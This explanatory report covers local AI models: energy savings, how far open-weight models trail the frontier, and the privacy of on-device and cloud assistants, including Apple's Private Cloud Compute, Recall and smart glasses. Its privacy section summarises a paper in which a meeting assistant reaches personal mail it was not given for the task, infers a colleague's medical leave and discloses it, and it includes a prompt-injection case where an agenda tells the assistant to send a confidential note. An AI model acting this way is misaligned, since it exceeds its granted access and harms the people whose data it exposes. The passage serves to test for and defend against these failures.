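Local models might still save energy overall if they are small and answer questions that would otherwise go to a large one. This requires a router, a program that selects where to send each question before any model answers it. Some routers convert the question into a list of numbers and compare it with earlier questions, while others use a small language model to make the selection.

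Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80.2 million questions. In the baseline, Qwen3-235B answered all of them on data-centre chips, 16 at a time. In the alternatives, a router could send questions to four smaller models running on M4 Max computers.

| Router | Energy saved | Compute saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
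| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The researchers' summary figure of 60 to 80% spans the top two rows. They consider 80% accuracy realistic because earlier routers reached 70 to 85%.

The simulation understates the harm of routing mistakes because it sends every misrouted question to the large model, which wastes energy but never makes an answer worse. A real router will also keep some hard questions on the device, and the user may not notice when the answer is wrong. The cost figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, where Qwen3-4B was free at the time. They leave out what a user pays for a computer and electricity.

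The researchers explain that the savings come mainly from using smaller models. A provider could run the same small models in its data centre and, given the results for energy per question, would probably save more. So the savings also don't show that the work should move to people's devices.

A stronger reason to use local machines may be a shortage of data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Local machines could take some of that load. Total energy use might not fall, however, because assistants that run all day could use more energy than efficient models save, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge.

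### Longer tasks

Much of what people now ask AI systems to do takes many steps, such as fixing a program or researching a topic, and single-question tests don't measure it. An appendix to the study covers two tests of such work. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that require tools, and TerminalBench 2 has 80 tasks on a computer's command line.

The researchers ran a compressed version of MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model, on the M4 Max and the full-precision version on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The Mac completed 14.2% of the GAIA tasks and the server 16.4%. On TerminalBench 2, the Mac completed 37.5% and the server 39.7%. Both differences are within the margin of error. The Mac took about 11 times as long per query and used more than twice the energy.

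This suggests that compressing a model and running it on a Mac reduces accuracy only slightly, even on long tasks. The researchers call it a sanity check, and it doesn't show how far local models trail the best hosted ones because the appendix includes no closed models.

### How many months behind?

Percentages on a test go out of date quickly. The Stanford comparison used the leading closed models of October 2025, which their makers have since replaced. A more durable measure is the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it.

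Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models for a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It considered models that fit entirely on Nvidia's RTX 4090 or 5090 when compressed to 4 bits. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, released by the Korean company LG in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's o1 had reached 75% seven months earlier.

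The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU Pro and 6.3 on an index that includes both. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with that, although voters may value different things from those the benchmarks measure.

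Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model released in February 2026, has 35 billion weights, which is small enough for an RTX 5090 at 4 bits. In Epoch's 2026 data, it scored 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass that score, in April 2025, about ten months earlier. This is only one model, and its score has a wide margin of error, but the comparison gives no sign that the lag for consumer cards has shrunk.

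Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in its previous study. This comparison included open models of any size, some far too large for a home computer. Epoch treated an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag grows to six months.

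The size of the gap supports the same conclusion. The best open models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 index points, or about seven months of progress at Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year. The real lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their strongest models.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that two large open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking skills. The lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

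Both open models lagged further behind closed ones on a long task than on short ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this task, GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, but they suggest that open models trail further when they have to work alone for a long time.

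A newer test is another reason for caution about saying the gap is shrinking. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, evaluated Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking tasks. The report describes the gap as a difference in performance and doesn't convert it to months.

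### Why a phone lags further than a workstation

None of these estimates covers phones. The closest available estimate for phones is from Tunguz, an investor, who calculates on his blog that Google's Gemma 4 E4B, running on a phone, matched GPT-4o 23 months after the latter's release. He relies on a single programming benchmark, so the figure is at best a rough indication.

One would expect a longer lag for phones. Epoch estimates that an RTX 5090 can hold about 40 billion weights at 4 bits each, while a phone with 4 GB of free memory can hold about 7 billion. Phones are also slower when running the same model. In the Stanford study, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B took 3.5 seconds per question on the M4 Max and 37 seconds on an iPhone 16 Pro. Accuracy fell from 44.5% to 38.0%, which the study attributes to the phone's compression method and limited memory. The phone used less than half as much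 energy per question, so it may still suit simple requests.

Speed matters more for models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch notes that such models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. A warm iPhone running a much smaller model sustained 24 tokens per second, and at that speed a 20,000-token answer would take about 14 minutes. A phone may therefore have to use less reasoning as well as a smaller model.

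Many people also keep a phone for years, and few existing phones can run the newest Gemini Nano. The lag may therefore be much longer for the phone someone owns than for the latest phone.

### What a lag means for policy

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare. While only closed models have a dangerous capability, their providers can monitor its use and block accounts, and defenders with access can look for weaknesses first. Once a comparable open-weight model is released, nobody can withdraw every copy.

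In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If a lag of 4 to 7 months held, open-weight models would match them between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results don't predict this, and the wide gap for Kimi K3 is a reason to expect a longer wait. A government would lose little by planning around four months if the wait turned out to be longer, but it could be caught unprepared if it planned around a year.

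For misuse, the lag for open-weight models of any size matters most, because an attacker doesn't need a model that fits on a phone. Anyone can rent a server, and the price may be low. AISI estimates that one long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The longer lag for models that run on phones matters more for what assistants can do offline or without sending data off the device.

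A later model may also need much less training compute to reach similar capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150. Epoch estimates that training it took about an eleventh as much compute as training GPT-5, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. A legal threshold based on training compute could therefore cover the first model to have a capability but miss a later open-weight model that makes the capability widely available.

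## Where does personal data go when the model runs on the device?

Even when a model on a phone is weaker than one in a data centre, it has the advantage that the user's text need not leave the phone. If the text stays there, the provider has no prompts to log, lose in a break-in or hand over to a court. Data that exists only on users' devices has no central point of attack, according to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's original account of its server system. Anyone who wanted to read many people's prompts would have to get into each phone separately. Users can partly check this by putting the phone in flight mode. If a summary still appears, no server produced it, although the app could send the text later.

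Local inference protects only the copy of the data that the model reads. When an app asks the model to summarize a message from a clinic, the app may keep its own copy of the message, and so may the mail provider or messaging service that delivered it.

### An assistant that reads calendar, mail and drafts

In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026), who both work at Google, argue that where computation happens settles only one privacy question. An assistant built into an operating system also chooses which personal data to combine, what to remember and what to do with the result. Chung and Badhe describe six ways this can go wrong, using the example of an assistant that prepares its user for a meeting and offers to send a follow-up email. The user has allowed it to read one calendar event, a folder of meeting documents and some work messages. The table shows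 what each failure would look like in such an assistant.

| Failure | What goes wrong | In the meeting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Access expansion | The assistant reaches sources outside its task | It searches the user's personal mail as well as the work messages |
| Context assembly and collapse | Information from one part of life shapes another | A friend's message about an illness colours the notes for a business meeting |
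| Inference amplification | The assistant derives a sensitive fact that no source states | From cancelled appointments and a half-written draft, it concludes that a colleague is about to take medical leave |
| Persistence and secondary use | Data or conclusions outlast the task | It remembers the conclusion and uses it to prepare a different meeting |
| Actionable disclosure | The assistant acts on information it should not have used | The follow-up email to a client mentions the leave |
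| Governance drift | A later change widens what the assistant may read, keep or send | After an update it also reads chat messages, and nobody reviews the change |

The first four failures can all happen with the phone in flight mode. A conclusion the assistant draws from the owner's messages can do harm without leaving the phone, because other people may have access to it. If only the owner ever had access, the conclusion would harm nobody, since the owner could have worked it out from the same messages. Chung and Badhe point out that a partner may share the device, an employer may administer it, and a journalist or lawyer may be forced to open it. Someone who would once have needed hours to read through another person's messages could ask the assistant one question instead.

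Personal data is also harder to delete than it looks, because deleting a file doesn't necessarily delete what an assistant has derived from it. An assistant may turn one meeting note into a short extract, a summary, an inferred fact about a colleague, several log entries and an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, which programs use for searching). Chung and Badhe warn against treating embeddings as harmless technical data, because they can reveal what the text said.

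Actionable disclosure can also start with an outsider. In one example, a meeting agenda contains an instruction to send a confidential note to a supplier. The assistant should treat the agenda as text to read. But a language model receives the agenda and its user's instructions in the same stream of tokens and may follow either, and running it locally does not protect against this.

Chung and Badhe suggest testing for such failures with planted codewords. The tester puts one codeword in a document that the assistant is allowed to use and another in personal mail, next to a remark about medical leave. The assistant fails if the second codeword or the remark influences its output, even in paraphrase. Even if twelve runs show no such influence, Chung and Badhe would call the result inconclusive until the tester had shown that the runs covered enough situations and had repeated them after updates.

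Siri AI, the assistant Apple began releasing in beta in September 2026, can draw on messages, emails and photos. It finds them through a search index on the phone (SlashGear, *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*). To carry out tasks across apps, it needs deep access to data that Apple had restricted for years, according to Sullivan's *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (2026). In November, Apple released an early preview that lets other developers build more actions for Siri, according to Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). Each new action makes the assistant more useful but also adds a way for one app's data to leave through another.

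### What the vendors' documents establish

Chung and Badhe then checked how far the vendors' own documents support their privacy claims about four components: the 2025 version of Apple's Foundation Models interface, which lets apps use the on-device model; Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the device; the Android service AICore, which runs Gemini Nano; and Microsoft Recall, which keeps searchable snapshots of a Windows user's screen.

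The ratings cover five kinds of control. Level 0 requires positive evidence that a control is missing. A general policy or a broad setting gets level 1, and a control designed for the particular feature gets level 2. Level 3 also requires enforcement and test results. If the documents don't show which level applies, the rating is "undetermined".

| Component | Limits on the data used | Separation of contexts | Memory and deletion | Tools and cloud fallback | Accountability and updates |
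|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| AICore and Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

All four components reach level 1 in the first two columns because they have coarse boundaries. AICore, for example, keeps each app's request apart from the others. None of the documents describes a control that would limit an assistant to the sources a particular task needs, and the meeting assistant lacks such a control. The fourth column is undetermined for all four because the documents don't fully specify what notice people get when a component calls a tool or sends data elsewhere.

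Chung and Badhe based these ratings on documents and ran none of the software, so a component may protect people better or worse than its rating suggests, and nothing could reach level 3 without test results. They also rated their own employer's product. A colleague at Google repeated the ratings and agreed on 19 of 20, but 12 of those 20 came from columns in which every component scored the same. They disagreed only on AICore's accountability, which the author had rated level 1 and the colleague "undetermined". Chung and Badhe published the colleague's more cautious rating.

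### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Even when a device has its own model, data most obviously leaves it when the device falls back on a cloud server. The server normally has to read a request to answer it. Homomorphic encryption would let it compute on encrypted text, but engineers still considered this too slow for large models when the security company Trail of Bits assessed Apple's design in *PCC* (2024). Apple instead tries to build servers that decrypt a request without letting anyone, including Apple's own staff, see it. The process has four steps.

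First, the device has to prove that it may use the service without revealing whose request it is sending. As Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, describe it, the device identifies itself to an Apple identity service and receives a long-lived token. It exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens and attaches one to each request. Apple signs both kinds of token without seeing them, through a method called a blind signature:

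1. The device chooses a token m and a random number r. It sends m × rᵉ mod N, where N and e are Apple's public key and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N.
2. Apple's server raises this to its secret power d and returns the result, which equals mᵈ × r mod N.
3. The device divides out r and is left with mᵈ mod N, a valid signature on a token that the server never saw.

Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the method also works with small numbers, such as N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. If the device chooses token 5 and random number 2, it computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The server computes 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and the device halves this to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the token. When signing, the server receives only 7 and returns 28, so it can't recognise 5 or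 14 when the token comes back.

Blind signing guarantees that the token doesn't reveal the user's identity, but it can't hide a name that appears in the request itself, and a message from a clinic will usually contain one.

Second, the request travels through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the device's network address but can't decrypt the request, and Apple's systems receive the request without the address. This separation depends on the two companies not combining their records, which the user can't check.

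Third, the device encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. A server's security chip signs a statement of which software the server is running (attestation). The device checks this statement against a public log, from which Apple can't remove entries without being noticed, and sends the request only if the software is listed. Apple therefore can't secretly give one server a version that copies requests. The device also encrypts each request for only a few servers, and the system that proposes them has no information about who the user is. An attacker who captured one server would therefore see only a small share of requests and couldn't target a particular user.

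Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of faults. Apple relies on outside researchers to look for faults, and it promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging it. A version could therefore handle requests for almost three months before anyone outside Apple could examine it. Apple publishes the compiled programs, but source code for only some of the parts that matter most for security. Users must also trust the hardware, which Apple designs and certifies. An outside observer monitors the checks on new servers, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the controls over how Apple sets up those servers. Chung and Badhe note that this examination didn't cover how the AI service behaves.

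Fourth, the server deletes the request once it has replied. Cryptography can't guarantee that a computer deletes data it has read, so this step depends on the software working as intended. Apple adds safeguards in case it doesn't. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and they regularly recycle the memory that handles requests. Each restart also changes the server's storage encryption key, which makes any data left in storage unreadable.

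According to Chung and Badhe, Apple's Private Cloud Compute can now keep an encrypted key-value cache (the model's working record of the text so far) between turns in longer conversations. It can't read the stored cache until the user's device supplies the key again. This is much safer than keeping an ordinary chat log, but it complicates the promise that nothing remains.

All four steps start after the phone has put the request together. If the meeting assistant wrongly includes a friend's message, Private Cloud Compute will protect that message in transit and delete it afterwards, but won't remove it from the request.

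### What Dittmar and colleagues found on real devices

Dittmar and colleagues, most of them at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam and the Technical University of Darmstadt, examined how Apple's devices carry out this protocol. They took apart the software of macOS 15.5 on a Mac mini and then confirmed that an iPhone 16 with iOS 26.2 used the same design. Both versions came before Siri AI. The devices did follow the published protocol, with several deviations in how the system handled tokens:

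- Tokens taken from another Mac worked, even in combination with the first Mac's own tokens. Apple's documentation says that the server checks whether a one-time token came from the long-lived token sent with it.
- A one-time token worked between two and five times before the server rejected it.
- The server accepted a long-lived token after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros. Apple's published source code contains a check that should have caught this, but the check appeared to be switched off.
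- Each one-time token comes with an extra random value, called a salt, which makes it possible to work out which long-lived token it came from.

The first three mainly weaken Apple's ability to limit abuse of the service. They don't let an outsider read anyone's request, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. They matter more as evidence about the system's transparency, because Apple asks people to trust the service on the grounds that researchers can inspect its code, and the running service didn't behave as its code and documentation had led them to expect.

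The salt affects privacy more directly, because someone who had it and both tokens could tell which requests came from the same device. Only the server that processes the request receives all three, which limits the risk. But that server gets the long-lived token with every request, so an attacker who controlled it could probably recognise a returning device without the salt.

Dittmar and colleagues reported all of this to Apple before submitting their paper. Apple acknowledged the reports, thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but it did not change the protocol or the checks.

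### Who decides whether a request goes to the cloud?

The same study shows that users could not easily tell where a request went. A background program on the device selected either the local model or the server, without displaying which one it used. The researchers found no setting that would restrict Apple's AI features to local models.

A user could not easily guess which tasks send data off the device. On macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting a text stayed on the Mac, while summarizing it or turning it into a list sent it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. In the Mail app, suggested replies and summaries requested by the user also went to the server.

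The paper is inconsistent about automatic mail summaries. Its text states that once a user turns on Apple's AI features, the device sends all their emails to the cloud for summarizing, but its list of tested features classifies the automatic summaries shown in the inbox as local. If the list is right, only some emails left the device. In either case, a user could easily have sent private mail to a server while believing that the phone was summarizing it.

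Apple has since made part of this more visible. Christoffel reported in July that a popup now accompanies features that use Google's servers (*Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google Cloud*, 2026). SlashGear explains that iOS 27 users can also export a report of the requests their iPhone sent to Private Cloud Compute. Users can check past requests this way, but they can't use the report to stop a request before it is sent.

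Other apps can also send personal data to outside companies, because Apple lets developers connect the same programming interface to its own servers or to a provider such as Anthropic or Google. Apple's engineers explained in *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, that the guarantees of Private Cloud Compute don't cover outside providers, which apply their own rules on storage and access. The app's developer is responsible for telling users where their data goes.

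### Apple's software on Google's machines

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. Apple then extended it to Nvidia graphics processors in Google's cloud. These run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple's largest model, which handles the most demanding requests, such as those that require several tools. Apple's two other server models still run on Apple chips.

Google now physically holds machines that process Apple users' requests, so the design has to protect those requests from Google's staff as well as Apple's. The basic method is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and isolated even from the machine's operator. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Intel's processors and Nvidia's graphics chips isolate the work on Google's machines, while Google's Titan chip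 checks that each machine has started with the right software. The software that manages the machines, which Google and Apple wrote, is open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system, which should make it hard to add a compromised one unnoticed. For components that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, the attestation must also rest on security chips from at least two independent manufacturers, so a flaw in one company's chip shouldn't be enough to make the phone accept a compromised component. Apple alone approves the software, and its devices don't trust any other software.

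Apple warned in June that these protections would reach full strength gradually over the summer preview period. People who tried the new features early therefore had less protection than the finished design describes, although Apple didn't specify which parts were missing. The arrangement also involves more companies than the original. Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia all make parts that have to work correctly, even if the design limits the damage one faulty part could do.

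### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar system for its Gemini models, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google promises the same security and privacy assurances that people expect from processing on the device. The models run on Google's own AI chips.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system, beginning in spring 2025. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) say the system is meant to be as private as local computing, which is a more careful claim than Google's. They reviewed selected aspects of the system and warn, as is usual in most such reports, that their review doesn't guarantee security.

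Apple committed to publishing every version of its server software and built its devices to reject any version missing from the public log. Google relied on the outside review for its first release and planned deeper independent checks for later. Specialist reviewers may find faults that nobody else would look for, but their review covers the system at one time, while a public log also covers each later version. Chung and Badhe did not include Google's Private AI Compute in their audit, so there is no rating to compare with Apple's.

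### Learning from data that stays on the phone

Everything so far concerns running a finished model. Companies also want to improve their models, and what people type is valuable for that. Apple states that it doesn't train its foundation models on users' private data or on their interactions with its features. Federated learning is a way to learn from such data without collecting it. The server sends the current model to many phones, each phone trains it briefly on its own data, and the phones send back the changes to the weights instead of the data. The server then combines these changes:

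new weight = old weight + sum over phones of (phone's share of the examples × phone's change)

Suppose a weight is 0.50. One phone trains on 100 sentences and computes a change of +0.04. Another trains on 300 sentences and computes a change of −0.02. The server averages the changes in proportion to the number of sentences, so the new weight is 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.04 − 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.495. It does this for every weight, over many rounds and usually with far more phones.

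The changes a phone reports can still reveal the data it trained on. A simple layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant called the bias. When the phone trains on a single example, the change to each weight is an error signal times the matching input, and the change to the bias is the error signal alone. If the inputs are 3, 0 and 5 and the error signal is 0.2, the phone reports changes of 0.6, 0 and 1.0 to the weights and 0.2 to the bias. Anyone who sees this update can recover the inputs exactly by dividing the first three numbers by the fourth.

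Training on many examples blends their effects, which makes each one harder to recover exactly. An attacker can still search for inputs that would have produced the same update, and this works best when the phone has trained on only a few examples. Many language models also store a separate list of numbers for each word in their vocabulary, and training on a phone may change only the lists for words its owner typed. The update can then reveal which words the owner typed, including an unusual name or the name of a medicine, without revealing their order.

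One common defence is secure aggregation, in which phones add random numbers that cancel out across the group. If one phone's change is 2 and another's is 5, the first might send 2 + 7 = 9 and the second 5 − 7 = −2. Neither number means much alone, but they add up to the correct total of 7. The server can recover the group's combined change but nothing about either phone's share, provided that enough phones are real and the server's operator doesn't control the rest.

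The total can still expose someone if only one person in the group used a rare phrase. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much any one person can contribute and adding random noise to the total. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so the result reveals very little about whether a given person took part. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the formal guarantee is very weak. A company's statement that it uses differential privacy is therefore hard to judge unless the company also gives the value of ε and says whether the guarantee covers all of a person's data or only a single message.

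The best-known deployment is Gboard, Google's keyboard app. Google began testing federated learning there in 2017 and has used it to improve the words the keyboard suggests. Phones train the model while they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so the owner doesn't notice. Google has since added differential privacy to the training. The method suits this task because a keyboard model is small enough to train on a phone, and the noise that differential privacy adds matters less when millions of people take part. A phrase that only a few people use tends to be lost in that noise, which protects those people but also means the keyboard won't learn to suggest it.

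## What do always-on assistants record, and about whom?

Gboard learns from what a phone's owner types. An always-on system, which senses or acts in the background without anyone activating it, also picks up what other people say, write and do near the device. The owner chose the device and can usually change its settings, but the other people may not know it is there.

Running a large model continuously would drain a phone in a few hours, so most always-on devices work in stages. A smart speaker holds the last few seconds of sound in a buffer, which it continually overwrites. A very small neural network scores how closely the latest sound resembles the wake phrase. If the score passes a threshold, the speaker starts a larger model, which may check the phrase again before transcribing or recording what follows.

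The maker has to choose that threshold. A high threshold makes the speaker miss some of its owner's commands, while a low one makes it wake by mistake and record people who weren't talking to it. Suppose the detector makes two decisions per second, or 172,800 a day. If one in 100,000 is a false alarm, the speaker wakes by mistake about 1.7 times a day.

Some systems record without a wake phrase. Microsoft Recall, for example, saves a screenshot every few seconds. A pendant that logs its wearer's conversations may start transcribing whenever it detects speech, no matter who is talking.

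After recording, the device may keep the raw audio, a transcript, a summary or an index of embeddings for searching. Sixteen hours of uncompressed speech, at a quality common in speech recognition, take up about 1.8 GB. A transcript of the same period, at 150 words per minute, takes up less than 1 MB, so a year of talking 16 hours a day would produce roughly 315 MB of text. Storage therefore puts almost no limit on how long a device can keep transcripts. Deleting the audio removes voices and background noise, but the transcript still contains what people said. A summary usually keeps only the main points.

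A searchable history reveals more than any single moment in it, because one search can bring together hints from different days. In the meeting-assistant example, cancelled appointments and a half-written draft together revealed a colleague's medical leave. A screen history may also hold web pages the owner has closed and messages the sender has since deleted, so a thief who gets into the computer may find more than the files on it that day.

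### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a chip for AI work. The feature saves pictures of the screen so that people can find something they saw weeks ago by describing it. At one picture every five seconds, it would take up to 5,760 in an eight-hour working day, and many would show emails and chats that other people wrote.

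The first version of Windows Recall kept its database unencrypted. Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher, released a tool to show how easily an attacker could extract it, and Microsoft put the launch on hold in June 2024, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

Microsoft then redesigned the feature. Its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes a version that stays off unless the user turns it on. Windows encrypts each picture with a separate key and ties the keys to the computer's security chip and the user's sign-in. Searches run in a secure enclave, a part of memory that even an administrator's software can't read. Users must identify themselves with a face or fingerprint before they search, and must do so again after a while. They can exclude apps and websites or delete the pictures from a chosen period. A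 filter is meant to keep out passwords and card numbers, and the pictures stay on the computer. According to a chronology by Vivian Voss, Microsoft missed a planned date in October 2024, started testing this version with volunteers in November and released it generally in April 2025.

Signal still considered chats in its messaging app at risk from Microsoft Recall. Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read them, but Recall captures the screen after the recipient's computer has decrypted them. In May 2025, Signal's Windows app began to make its window appear blank in every screenshot, using a setting that film services use to prevent copying. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), Signal's announcement, criticizes Microsoft for giving app developers no finer control, even though Recall already exempts private browser windows. The block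 may also stop screen readers and magnifiers from working properly, so users can turn it off after a warning, which means a sender's protection depends on the recipient's settings.

In 2026 Hagenah published a second tool. This time he objected that the protection ends too early, though he found no fault with the encryption or the enclave. "The vault door is titanium. The wall next to it is drywall," he wrote, as quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim*. To show a search result, Windows has to decrypt it and pass it to an ordinary program that displays the timeline. That program lacks the enclave's protection, so once the user has signed in, other software running under the same account can get at the content.

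Microsoft replied that this is not a vulnerability. David Weston, a vice president for security, said the access Hagenah demonstrated was consistent with the intended protections and did not bypass a security boundary. Thurrott agrees with Microsoft, arguing that a program someone runs after signing in to Windows can reach what that person can see. Microsoft's 2024 description placed the display program outside the enclave and labeled it untrusted, but it also said the expiring permission restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in. According to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks*, Hagenah argues that his tool rides along in exactly this way.

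Microsoft seems right that Recall works as designed, but that doesn't make the design safe enough for what it stores. Malware on any PC can start taking screenshots once it arrives, but on a PC with Recall it may also obtain a record of the months before. The user decides whether to turn Recall on, but the record includes the words of other people who had no part in that decision.

### Glasses, pendants and the people near them

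A wearable device can capture anyone who comes near, while a screen recorder captures other people only when they appear on the screen. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses reportedly have about 76% of the world market for smart glasses, according to Mondaq's *Smart Glasses, Sighting The Risks*. On 23 September 2026 Meta unveiled a third generation, along with its first model without a camera.

The glasses show a light while they take photos or videos, and the camera stops working if someone covers or tampers with the light, according to Malaysiakini's *Privacy and consent in the age of smart glasses*. However, Help Net Security's *Smart glasses are back, privacy issues included* (2026) cites reports that some owners pay a third party to disable the light. US senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey have also asked Meta what testing it did on AI functions that use the camera without turning on the light.

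By default, photos and videos from Meta's glasses go to the wearer's phone and reach Meta's servers only if the wearer shares them with an AI or cloud service. Voice recordings made after the wake phrase go straight to the cloud, where Meta may keep them for up to a year to improve its products. Wearers can delete these recordings manually but can't opt out. Two Swedish newspapers reported in 2026 that workers at a Kenyan subcontractor could view intimate footage from the glasses. People in that footage may have trusted the wearer without considering that a reviewer in another country might see it.

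The best-documented misuse is secret filming of women. One woman talked to a man in what looked like ordinary sunglasses and later found a video of the conversation online with almost a million views. In October 2025 the University of San Francisco warned students about a man wearing Ray-Ban Meta glasses who was approaching women on and around campus. Researchers at the University of Sydney analysed 350 public Instagram videos linked to pick-up-artist communities. They classified about 60% of the interactions in the covert first-person videos as potential harassment. Because the researchers chose videos linked to these communities, the figure doesn't measure how most people use such glasses.

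Face recognition would make this worse, because a stranger could learn a woman's name as well as film her. Two Harvard students have shown that footage from the glasses can be used to identify strangers by connecting it to an outside face recognition service. Meta left face recognition out of the first generation of the glasses, but in October 2026 the Hamburg data protection authority reported that the software already contains inactive structures for it.

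Researchers know little about how often bystanders notice a recording. France's data protection authority surveyed more than 2,000 adults in 2026, and 67% considered smart glasses a risk to privacy, but that figure measures concern about the glasses, not how often people notice them recording. The overview *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) includes a study of how wearers manage recording around other people, but notes that the study relies on wearers' accounts and doesn't measure how often bystanders notice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that a slight gesture or a voice command can start a recording, which leads some bystanders to assume that the glasses record all the time.

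Some people don't notice when a stranger is filming them with smart glasses, and others worry about glasses that are off. A customer at a Manhattan beauty salon was uneasy when she saw her beautician wearing Ray-Ban Metas. The beautician said the batteries were flat, but the customer couldn't check and remained uneasy. A working recording light only partly solves this, because people have to know what the light means and trust that nobody has tampered with it.

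Pendants and wristbands that transcribe conversations are even harder to recognise than camera glasses because they have no lens. People who avoid anyone wearing camera glasses may still talk freely to someone wearing one of these devices.

### OpenAI's planned speaker

OpenAI is developing a portable speaker without a screen, together with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. The device is not yet on sale, and the details here come from press reports rather than an OpenAI announcement. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) describes a camera and a face recognition feature similar to Apple's Face ID. It also describes an internal presentation in which OpenAI told employees that the speaker would observe its users and suggest actions, such as going to bed early before a morning meeting.

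By July, reports also described a battery for carrying the speaker from room to room and small moving parts to make it seem alive, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026). In August, New Atlas' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-designed AI device targets home use* gave a price of $300 to $400 and a 2027 launch, and noted that nobody outside the company knew how much processing would happen on the device.

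To suggest a bedtime unasked, the speaker would have to detect who is in the room and what they are doing before anyone speaks to it. A wake phrase therefore couldn't limit what the device senses, as it does for an ordinary smart speaker. Local processing would keep images of the home off OpenAI's servers, but children and visitors would still be in view of a camera that the owner had agreed to on their behalf.

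### Can a bystander refuse?

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to recordings of identifiable people but exempts purely personal use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted a statement on smart glasses on 13 October 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026), the exemption may cover sharing a video with a friend or using the glasses as a translator in private, but it does not cover posting the video publicly or wearing the glasses for work.

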